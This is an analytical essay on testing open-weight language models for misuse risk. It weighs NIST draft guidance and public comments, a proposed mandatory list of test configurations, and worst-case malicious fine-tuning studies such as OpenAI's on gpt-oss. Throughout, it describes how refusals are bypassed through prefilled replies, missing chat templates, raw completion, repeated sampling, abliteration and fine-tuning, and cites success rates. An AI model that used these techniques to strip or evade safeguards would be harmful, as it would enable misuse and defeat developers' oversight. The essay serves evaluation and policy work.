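Some groups that wanted flexibility also asked for instructions. SIIA wanted NIST to give technical guidance for every recommended practice and to label any practice without it "aspirational". The AI Alliance asked for a framework for measuring the risk of misuse, and complained that NIST expected developers to follow safety protocols that nobody had written yet. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for guidelines tailored to closed and open-source models. Jung proposed two separate documents. Mozilla said the first draft was mainly about the closed models of big technology companies.

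SIIA wanted both because voluntary guidance can become mandatory. Lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, as Colorado did in its AI act, so developers might be required to follow a practice they can't yet carry out. That worry is a reason to oppose a premature list, and also a vague duty that a court might later interpret strictly.

The submissions on the second draft were more specific about evidence. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked how developers would know which safeguards reduce risk. It recommended studies to measure this, such as an uplift study (an experiment on how much a model helps people with a task) that gives different groups versions with different levels of safeguarding. Such a study would in effect compare test conditions, although the conditions would be levels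 of protection rather than prompts or templates. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy asked for an appendix with examples of deployment at different levels of access and openness.

In these submissions, the AI Alliance, SIIA, TechFreedom, CDT and Johns Hopkins did not mention prefills, chat templates or system prompts. The trade groups argued for flexibility and proportionality in general, not against a list of configurations, so applying their reasoning to configurations goes beyond what they argued.

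NIST partly met the demand for detail by adding Appendix C to the January draft. The appendix describes six kinds of test environment, from plain questions to physical experiments, and three ways to grade results. It is a guide to choosing tasks and includes almost nothing on the settings under which to run them. NIST also acknowledged in a footnote that the state of the science may make some objectives hard to achieve fully, which partly meets SIIA's request. NIST hasn't published a response to the comments on the second draft.

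### Two honest reports on the same model

The main problem with letting developers choose test conditions is that two of them can follow the same guidance and publish results that can't be compared. Suppose two companies release identical models. With a well-known prefill, the model gives a harmful answer to any dangerous question 3 percent of the time, independently for each reply. The first company uses the prefill, draws one reply to each question and reports a failure rate of about 3 percent. The second also uses the prefill but draws 20 replies to each question and counts the question as failed if any reply is harmful. It reports about 46 percent, since 1 − 0.97^20 is about 0.46.

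Both companies used a published attack, and both could call their work state of the art. A reader who saw only the two figures would conclude that the second model was 15 times worse. The second company looks worse because it tested more thoroughly, so a company that expects journalists or customers to compare the figures has a reason to stop at one reply.

Smaller choices can matter too. Schuett and colleagues cite research in which models' scores on popular multiple-choice benchmarks shifted substantially when testers changed only the order of the answers. Nobody would think of answer order as a safety setting, and a developer could change it without mentioning it.

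To object to the first company's test, a regulator would have to show that attackers would sample more than one reply, and that the state of the art includes doing so. That is easy in this example, but harder if the company had left out a technique that researchers had described once, on a different model. Under a fixed list, the regulator would only have to check whether the company had run the listed test. EPIC (2024), a privacy advocacy group, told NIST that developers would adopt the agency's practices faithfully only with strong incentives and accountability. It is difficult to hold developers accountable when they also decide how much testing is enough.

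### What documentation, outside evaluators and a margin of safety can repair

Defenders of flexibility can reply that a full description of each test can make results comparable even when the tests differ. If the first company publishes its prefill, sampling settings and number of replies, anyone can see why its figure is so low. An advantage of open weights is that outsiders can also rerun the test with 20 replies on exactly the same model, whereas an API provider could change the model or close the tester's account. The AI Alliance made a similar point when it said that outsiders can look for vulnerabilities that might stay hidden in closed models.

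The case for leaving the choice to developers depends on their documenting the tests in enough detail. In the July 2024 draft, NIST suggested that developers document "a summary of the strategies pursued by the red team", which would have shown readers whether the team had tried a prefill. The January draft dropped that item and asks for a high-level summary of results. CDT warned that vague or high-level documents easily fail to achieve their purpose. It asked NIST to explain what each document is for, and suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face set norms for documenting how developers manage misuse risk.

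However, publishing detailed test conditions can help attackers. SIIA feared that disclosures about misuse risks could become a roadmap for them, and a working prefill is a complete attack in one line. An API provider can block the prefill before describing it, but a developer of open weights can't, so it has a legitimate reason to withhold the information that would make its test comparable. NIST allows developers to limit the sharing of sensitive details to national security authorities, and the EU's AI Office receives its reports in confidence, so regulators may be able to compare tests that the public can't.

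A single outside evaluator could also make results comparable by testing many models in the same way, even if the guidance names no settings, much as the British and American institutes did when they measured Kimi K3 against GLM-5.2 and several closed models. If every developer chooses its own evaluator, however, the results will again be hard to compare because the evaluators will use different methods. NIST suggests that evaluators could help define standards. Developers would then still end up with something like a common list of test conditions, though specialists could revise it faster than officials could.

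The January draft is also weaker than the July draft on the independence of red teams. In July, NIST recommended relying on red teams of external experts who were meaningfully independent of the developer, but in January it made independence one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. CDT asked NIST to encourage developers to put independent experts on their red teams and to let independent evaluators examine a model before its release. The EU code already commits signatories to outside evaluation, with exemptions.

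In the July draft, the margin of safety was the buffer between the estimated risk and the company's own risk tolerance, and developers were to set a threshold for each threat. The January draft no longer ties the margin to a tolerance or recommends setting thresholds. The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. A developer that doesn't do this can see its results and then choose a margin that allows the release.

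Even a sincere developer would struggle to choose the right margin. In the example, the first company would have to assume that its true failure rate was 15 times the measured rate, which it could learn only by sampling more replies. A margin can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is a bad substitute for a test that the developer could have run the same day.

For a model behind an API, these remedies can make up for a good deal of freedom in testing, because the provider can correct its mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed a new practice of this kind, in which developers would study the misuse that got past their defences and regularly close the gaps. A developer that has published its weights can use what it learns only in its next model. If an outsider reruns the first company's test a week after release and finds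 the 46 percent, the result will warn other developers and embarrass the company, but the copies already downloaded will not change. Unless an independent evaluator gets the model before release, the developer's choice of test conditions therefore matters most for open-weight models, because later scrutiny can't fix those copies.

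## The case for a required list of configurations

The opposite view is that guidance should name a minimum set of configurations and require every developer of an open-weight model to test under each one. The set would include at least five departures from the developer defaults: no system prompt, an altered or missing chat template, raw completion, a prefilled reply, and varied sampling settings. Developers could add other tests. If the list also fixed the number of replies, the two hypothetical companies that reported 3 percent and 46 percent for identical models would have published similar figures.

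The argument has three premises. First, changing any of these settings takes an attacker almost no effort, because ordinary software for running models supports all five changes. Second, everyone who downloads the weights can make these changes. Third, some models that refuse under the default settings answer after one of these changes, so a default test makes them look safer than they will be after release. The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third depends on measurements, which support it much more consistently for prefills than for the other four changes.

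### Who argues for a list

Researchers have supplied most of the evidence for a list but have rarely asked governments to adopt one. The nearest published argument, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), is aimed at other researchers. In it, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues point out that papers often leave out the chat template, the system message or the numerical precision, although all of these affect the results. To make published attacks and defences comparable, they want the field to standardise and document such details and to sample several replies under realistic settings. They also want conferences to make reproducibility requirements mandatory, in guidelines tailored to each subfield. Reviewers and conference organisers, rather than regulators, would enforce these requirements.

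*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes closer to a rule for developers. It recommends that testing before deployment cover the full range of set-ups that developers and downstream companies intend to use, because a model that behaves safely over a plain API connection may behave unsafely inside an agent. But the paper is about the software around agents, and its recommendation leaves out set-ups that only an attacker would use.

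Two other papers include fixed lists of test configurations, each for use in its own study. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how often models refuse legitimate biology questions, specified four alternative system-prompt conditions before running them, including one with no system prompt. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) proposes temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, with one reply at 0 and three at each of the others, for a total of seven replies per prompt.

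*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that their safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, without the test protocol or the conditions under which safety gets worse. Even the safety card the paper proposes leaves out prefills, templates and sampling settings, though it asks about role play, encoded text, translation and fine-tuning. The case for a required list is therefore mostly implied by research findings, and few people have had to defend it in detail.

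### Why refusals depend on the opening words

The usual explanation goes back to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base models, the versions before that training. The paper paired harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in the answer. KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mostly taught the models to begin with phrases such as "I cannot", and had changed little about what they would write after a different beginning. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

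Suppose, for illustration, that training has cut the chance of a compliant opening to 1 percent, but that the model still gives a harmful answer 95 percent of the time after such an opening. Under the defaults, the chance of a harmful answer is 0.01 × 0.95, or about 1 percent. If a user prefills the opening, the chance rises to 95 percent. A test under the defaults gives a good estimate of the 1 percent figure but almost no information about the 95 percent figure.

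*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a reason why training ends up this way. Training changes a model most where it predicted the next token badly. Once a refusal has begun with "I'm sorry, but I", even a model with no safety training predicts something like "can't" next, so training on the rest of the refusal changes the model very little. The paper argues that the weakness extends beyond the opening, since harmful text inserted later in a reply can also lead the model to continue with harmful content.

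The template also matters because, according to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is concentrated at the template's markers for the start of the assistant's turn. When the researchers inserted those markers again partway through a harmful reply, models became more likely to refuse. Dropping the template removes these markers, which would explain why refusals can weaken outside the trained format, but not how much they weaken for any particular model.

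### What prefills do to refusal rates

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of the defaults with prefills. The Huawei researchers tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families on about 22,000 harmful prompts from five public test sets, using the suggested sampling settings. They graded each reply by taking the majority of nine verdicts from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A reply counted as harmful if either the tested model's reasoning or its final answer was unsafe.

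They wrote text that resembled the start of compliant reasoning and put it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Only its position relative to the template's markers differed, so the comparison isolates the effect of that position. At the end of the user's message, the text raised the average harmful rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. At the start of the reply, the strongest version raised it by 35 points for replies with a reasoning stage and 41 points for replies without one. The second increase was a 3.4-fold rise, which implies a change from about 17 percent to about 59 percent. (The 17 percent is higher than an ordinary user would see, because two of the test sets include requests already rewritten as jailbreaks.)

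Results varied widely around the averages. Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct went from 0.6 percent to 96.5 percent in the worst comparison. The gpt-oss models were among the most resistant. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b produced nothing harmful under the strongest prefill as long as it reasoned first. When the testers skipped the reasoning and prefilled the answer directly, the rate was 35.2 percent. If a required list said only "prefilled reply", a developer could report just the zero percent result.

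The table gives results, in percent, for reasoning models on SORRY-Bench, another of the test sets. The last column counts only replies whose final answer was unsafe.

| Model | Text at end of user's message | Text at start of reply | Start of reply, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 5.8 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (earlier version) | 16.8 | 35.0 | 13.7 |
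| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.0 | 37.3 | 22.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.9 | 39.0 | 20.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 10.4 | 43.8 | 20.1 |
| Average of all nine models tested | 11.8 | 32.5 | 16.6 |

About half of the 32.5 percent average comes from replies with unsafe reasoning but an answer the grader accepted. Anyone who runs the weights can read the reasoning, so it makes sense to count it. But reasoning that considers a harmful request and ends in a refusal probably helps an attacker less than a full answer does. Moving the text into the reply roughly doubled the average rate for final answers alone, from 8.5 to 16.6 percent.

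*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) covers 50 models from six providers and reports that prefills affected all of them.

I think the spread between models supports a required list, though some object that one condition means different things for different models. If every model lost 40 points under a prefill, a regulator could subtract 40 from any default result. But the loss ranges from a few points to nearly a hundred, so the only way to learn how much a model loses is to test it.

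Li and colleagues also tested hosted models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose API accepted prefills, went only from 1.9 to 3.5 percent on AdvBench, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 1.5 to 75.8 percent. So a prefill doesn't always defeat a model. But a hosted service can have filters around the model, so the comparison can't show how much of Claude's resistance would remain in a downloaded copy.

These results don't measure how much a prefill would help a real criminal. The grader judged whether text was unsafe, not whether instructions in it would work. Given a prefill, the hypothetical Model C, which never learned the dangerous chemistry, might write a confident but useless recipe and still count as a failure. The study does show that, for most of the open models people were using at the end of 2025, refusals under the defaults are a poor guide to refusals under a prefill.

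### Raw completion, templates and system prompts

Li and colleagues came closest to testing raw completion with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that they reached through DeepSeek's own service. Through an interface that continues a passage of text instead of answering a chat message, the model gave harmful replies to 40.6 percent of AdvBench requests without any added text, compared with 1.7 percent through a chat interface. This result comes from one model on one company's service, and the two interfaces may differ in other ways. A tester with the weights could separate the causes of the gap.

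Changing the template can make a model look more or less safe. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack succeeded on 77 percent of requests with the template Meta recommends and on 85 percent with the Hugging Face version. Rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered the rate to 71 percent. Using no system message, the configuration on the proposed list, lowered it to 47 percent and made the model look much safer than the default did.

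Choosing one altered template to represent the others would also be hard. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions further trained on another model's outputs, and the further-trained versions tended to be less safe. It tested both with and without the chat format, then removed the template's role markers and other parts one at a time. The size of the safety loss changed with the format, but no single part of the template explained it across model families.

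Removing a system prompt seems to matter less than adding a prefill. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found that one model complied with 25.4 percent of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench on average with no system prompt, and 19.0 percent with a safety prompt. If a developer tested with such a prompt and then published the weights, anyone who ran the model without it would get the higher rate.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under each of eight kinds of system prompt, such as prompts that stressed answering and prompts that stressed refusing. They count ten of the 13 as open-weight but name only nine. The open-weight models got 850 requests each, and the three closed models got about 30 each. Llama-3.1-8B graded the replies.

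Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate two reasons for a high refusal rate. Let H be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Discriminability, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from safe ones. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures overall readiness to refuse, and a lower value means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

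The system prompts mainly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing. It was higher under the answering prompts for all 13 models. Discriminability changed little and varied mostly with the model. At these average criteria, a model with a typical d′ of 2.4 would refuse about 74 percent of harmful requests and 4 percent of safe ones under the answering prompts, compared with about 82 percent and 7 percent under the refusing prompts. This suggests that a user who replaces a strict system prompt gets a model somewhat more likely to answer both harmful and safe requests.

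That supports including system prompts on a list, but less strongly than it appears. The main statistical tests left out the condition with no system prompt, the one proponents care about. Each prompt was also designed for a single safety goal, whereas an attacker would write a prompt to get harmful answers. A human rater who checked 105 of the replies, all from the closed models, agreed with the grader on only 69 percent.

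### Sampling settings

Much of the research on attacks uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Beyer and colleagues object that people don't usually run chatbots that way, and that a model that looks robust under greedy decoding may still produce harmful replies a significant fraction of the time when it samples tokens instead.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how much temperature and random seed affect models' responses to plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. Larsen ran 876 requests through four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3), using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

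The label changes are weaker support for varied sampling than they appear, because many were between refusal and partial compliance and need not mean that the model became dangerous. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, and they are very different from the harms in NIST's draft or the EU code. Full compliance was lowest (3.0 percent) at the highest temperature, where Larsen suggests that replies may be too incoherent to engage with the request. Temperature also affects model families differently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that higher temperatures always raised the average harm score of Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

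A list could include several temperatures and still miss the main danger, which is repeated requests. Larsen's stability index is the share of replies that fall under the most common label, so a request that the model refuses 19 times out of 20 scores 0.95, well inside his stable range. But someone with the weights can repeat the request until the model complies.

Larsen's experiment also gives an idea of what automated variations cost. Larsen, the paper's only author, produced 70,080 replies. But his models were small, and a model with hundreds of billions of parameters costs far more to run.

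### What a grader counts as harmful

Almost all these rates come from an automated grader, and they also depend on which grader is used and how its instructions are worded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept one grader model and reworded its instructions in 12 ways. The measured harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, and most of the variation came from surface rewording. Beyer and colleagues compared two common graders on more than five million replies and found differences of up to 25 percent for particular attacks.

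A 6-point effect from removing a system prompt could therefore disappear if someone reworded the grader's instructions. The 35- to 41-point effect that Li and colleagues measured for prefills is harder to attribute to the grader, especially since the same grader judged the text in both positions. Of the five proposed conditions, prefills have by far the strongest evidence. The gap for raw completion is about as large but comes from a single model.

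Graders' errors can also be biased. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that safety classifiers can pass a harmful reply because it contains a phrase typical of refusals. Two of the nine classifiers tested are labelled QG and appear to belong to the Qwen3Guard family, which Li and colleagues used. If the flaw is common, tests under default settings, where refusal phrases are frequent, would miss some harmful replies, and prefills would look slightly worse by comparison.

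Repeated sampling can overstate how often a model fails. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies. A tester who draws 100 replies per request and counts the request as failed if any reply is flagged will record a failure for about 63 percent of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues advise checking such results by hand and suggest reading about 100 examples whenever an attack or defence is new, which is a small task compared with the rest of a safety evaluation.

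Hand-checking can also catch replies that comply but are useless, if the reader knows the subject. A volunteer can recognize gibberish, but only a chemist is likely to notice that a fluent answer about chemistry is wrong. Testing a list of configurations can therefore show with little effort how often refusals fail, but the developer still needs a capability test to know whether the failures matter.

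### Training for the list

Critics of lists fear that developers will train to the test, and Beyer and colleagues describe a defence with a similar problem. The defence, R2D2, trained a model against one automated attack that pushed it towards known opening phrases. The model also held up fairly well against other attacks that aimed for the same phrases, but it remained vulnerable to one that rewrote the request instead.

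Training against prefills could generalise just as poorly. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that the weakness extends to later parts of a reply. If so, a model trained to recover from a harmful opening could still fail when a user inserts text further along.

Some defences protect more than the first few words of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of this training spread across the assessment, whereas ordinary safety training mostly affects the opening, and it made the reply harder to make unsafe. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply's safety changed with it, and anyone running the weights can do the same. The method in *Any-Depth Alignment* relies on the software running the model to insert extra markers, and a downloader can leave that step out.

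Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also worry about superficial safeguards, but they blame the lack of common tests in which someone tampers with the model, mostly by fine-tuning. They warn that without such tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations. They also say that researchers don't yet know which attack configurations are necessary for a good stress test and which are redundant.

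The point about gaming answers part of the objection to a required list. A developer who trains a model to resist only a listed prefill has at least made the easiest attack harder, and a developer who faces no prefill test lacks that reason to try. The harm comes if regulators or customers treat a pass as proof of general robustness, so testers would still need unlisted prefills, including some placed later in the reply.

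## The case for testing the model with its safeguards removed

Some researchers and developers would assess an open-weight model as if it had no refusals. They care less about which prefill or template gets past the safety training, because they expect someone to train the refusals away after release. A regulator would test only what the model can do under strong elicitation. The hypothetical Models A and B would get the same verdict because both learned the dangerous chemistry, even though a prefill gets past only A's refusals. Model C would pass unless an attacker could easily teach it that chemistry.

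This view depends on refusals being cheap to remove, on releases being permanent, and on enough people trying.

### Why refusals might count for nothing

Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but the models do worse when a different team mounts the attack. In the best outside test result that Casper and colleagues know of, a model resisted several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights. They say that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. In their view, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder.

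They leave open whether attackers would struggle to find suitable training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think finding it is not a major obstacle, and cite research in which the model itself supplied the data. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, produced the framework jointly.

There is little dispute that a release of model weights cannot be rolled back. NIST's draft and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, both make this point. The model's refusals therefore have to withstand every attack that people invent while the model is in use, but testers can try only the attacks known before release.

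Even if few people try to remove a model's safeguards, one is likely to succeed and share the result. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If one download in 100,000 led to an attempt to strip the refusals, there would be 30 attempts a month. Suppose each attempt had a 1 percent chance of producing a good stripped copy that was then shared. After ten months and 300 attempts, the chance of at least one such copy would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. These rates are hypothetical and probably too low, since people have already published thousands of open-weight text models tuned to disable safeguards. In a pilot study of terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails on abliterated models, which have been edited to remove refusals.

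Sharing also weakens the distinction between skilled and unskilled attackers. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They stress that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, after which an ordinary user only has to download it. But they expect the risk from the largest models to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors, because those models take substantial computing power to fine-tune and run.

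### How far official texts and developers accept the argument

UK AISI takes the strongest position of any official body, calling worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning crucial for open-weight releases. NIST's draft lists fine-tuning as a way to maximise performance, and the EU code directs evaluators to test the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Both documents also cover safeguards under a separate heading, so they still give refusals some weight.

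Some developers accept the argument in principle. OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss model card that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and a closed model by the system its provider runs. They argue that an open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one, whose provider can reduce some of the risk with filters and account checks. Under their scheme, a developer may release weights in full only if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned variants.

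They cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as a careful release, in which vetted security partners tested the model before the weights came out. They don't say whether those tests included fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b remains the most detailed public example of a worst-case test before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model of this quality from scratch. To simulate that attacker, they fine-tuned a near-final version of the weights with the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

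Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding chosen outputs, was used to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals of such requests fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. The retained scores matter because a model ruined by the attack would pose no threat.

They then tried to make the model more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to browse the web while reasoning and fed it specialist data, some of it aimed at its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. They left out AI self-improvement because they judged the model far from dangerous there and thought a little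 fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

The main comparison was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, along with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the results of the fully fine-tuned gpt-oss on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | What it asks for | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
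|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, as multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols that aren't online | Worse | Better by a statistically significant margin |

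Gryphon Free Response is the best example of why proponents distrust default tests. The released model scored zero because it refused every question. Without refusals and with the extra training, it beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20 percent. The gain came partly from answering the questions and partly from new skill, which is why METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of capability.

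SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The attack barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused on these tests, so removing refusals could not help. It failed through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Other kinds of training and sampling added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might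 be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could already do. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases add up.

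### How much weight the study can bear

Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, which makes those models look weaker than they are and errs on the side of caution by overstating the risk that gpt-oss adds. But they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, because they used little training data and simple scaffolding, and didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

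METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as adopted and one, a request for clear criteria for rating a model "High", as partly addressed. OpenAI answered that request by saying it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check that fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how close either model came to the thresholds. A worst-case test is hard to use as a public safety case if nobody outside the company knows what score would have stopped the release.

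METR also notes that OpenAI didn't ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. The start-up would have no bad intentions, but its weights could help someone who wants to cause harm.

The August 2025 finding that an open model fell short of "High" is also little guide to one released today, because open models are now close behind closed ones in UK AISI's cyber tests. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at the same pace.

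### Who else has run such a test

In their review, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported a simpler version for Inkling, which came out on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company reports that it trained Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It found that the altered models gave no new uplift and performed about as well as existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

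This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. The post describes removing refusals but no attempt to teach the model dangerous skills, and it gives no scores. It covers Model A's weakness but does not show whether someone could teach Model C dangerous skills. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the result depended on Inkling being behind the frontier, and expects to change its approach as its models catch up.

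*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, proposes four evaluation approaches suited to open weights. Of the 37 model families it examined, all released between January 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

If some safeguards survived tampering, a regulator would have to take them into account, and the argument for ignoring a model's refusals in testing would be weaker. As of late 2025, this was mostly theoretical for commercial models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1.

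In research models, safeguards meant to resist tampering have mostly failed under outside attack. *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found that defences applied after the main training largely failed. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. The paper also criticises earlier studies for using inconsistent attacks and measures.

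Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has the best record, as UK AISI's study with EleutherAI found, but OpenAI had disappointing results after cutting several biology datasets roughly in half when training gpt-oss. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because halving the data is a much milder step than removing it. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics.

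Even thorough filtering of training data may leave capabilities that can be recovered. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which studied models trained on biological data rather than chat models, found that fine-tuning might restore capabilities the developers had tried to keep out. A filtered language model can also use a textbook or paper that someone gives it. The configuration for a worst-case test of such a model therefore needs to include documents and search tools as well as fine-tuning.

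### Does a list add anything after a worst-case test?

In theory, a worst-case test can't miss a danger that testing a list of configurations would catch. A default test measures how the released weights score on a dangerous task under the developer's settings. A list takes the highest score across several settings with the same weights. An ideal worst-case test takes the highest score across every setting and every version of the weights that an attacker could reach within a given budget. Those versions include the released weights, since an attacker can leave them unchanged, so the worst-case score must be at least as high as the highest score on the list. If the worst-case score is below the danger threshold, the default and list scores are too.

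A real test tries a few versions of the weights and perhaps one or two configurations, so its result is a lower bound on the true worst case and is sometimes far below it. A test that finds nothing does not establish an upper bound on what attackers could do, though Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as giving a tighter one. OpenAI used less demanding methods where it couldn't fine-tune. When the comparison models refused the Gryphon questions, Wallace and colleagues got around the refusals with jailbreaks and repeated sampling.

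The list still adds very little for ordinary models facing determined attackers. An attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed won't stop at a prefill, and a competent fine-tuning run removes the refusals that a prefill would have bypassed. If the model has the capability, a good result on the list wouldn't justify releasing it, and the developer would need some other reason.

Models hardened against fine-tuning are an important exception. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), prefills and abliteration, which require no training, succeeded 16 to 96 percent of the time against two representative defences, depending on the model and the benchmark. A tester who only tried to fine-tune such a model could conclude that its safeguards held, even though a much easier method would defeat them. The paper recommends both kinds of test. This is the strongest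 evidence that the list belongs even in a test for severe misuse, and it applies wherever a developer's case for release depends on resistance to fine-tuning.

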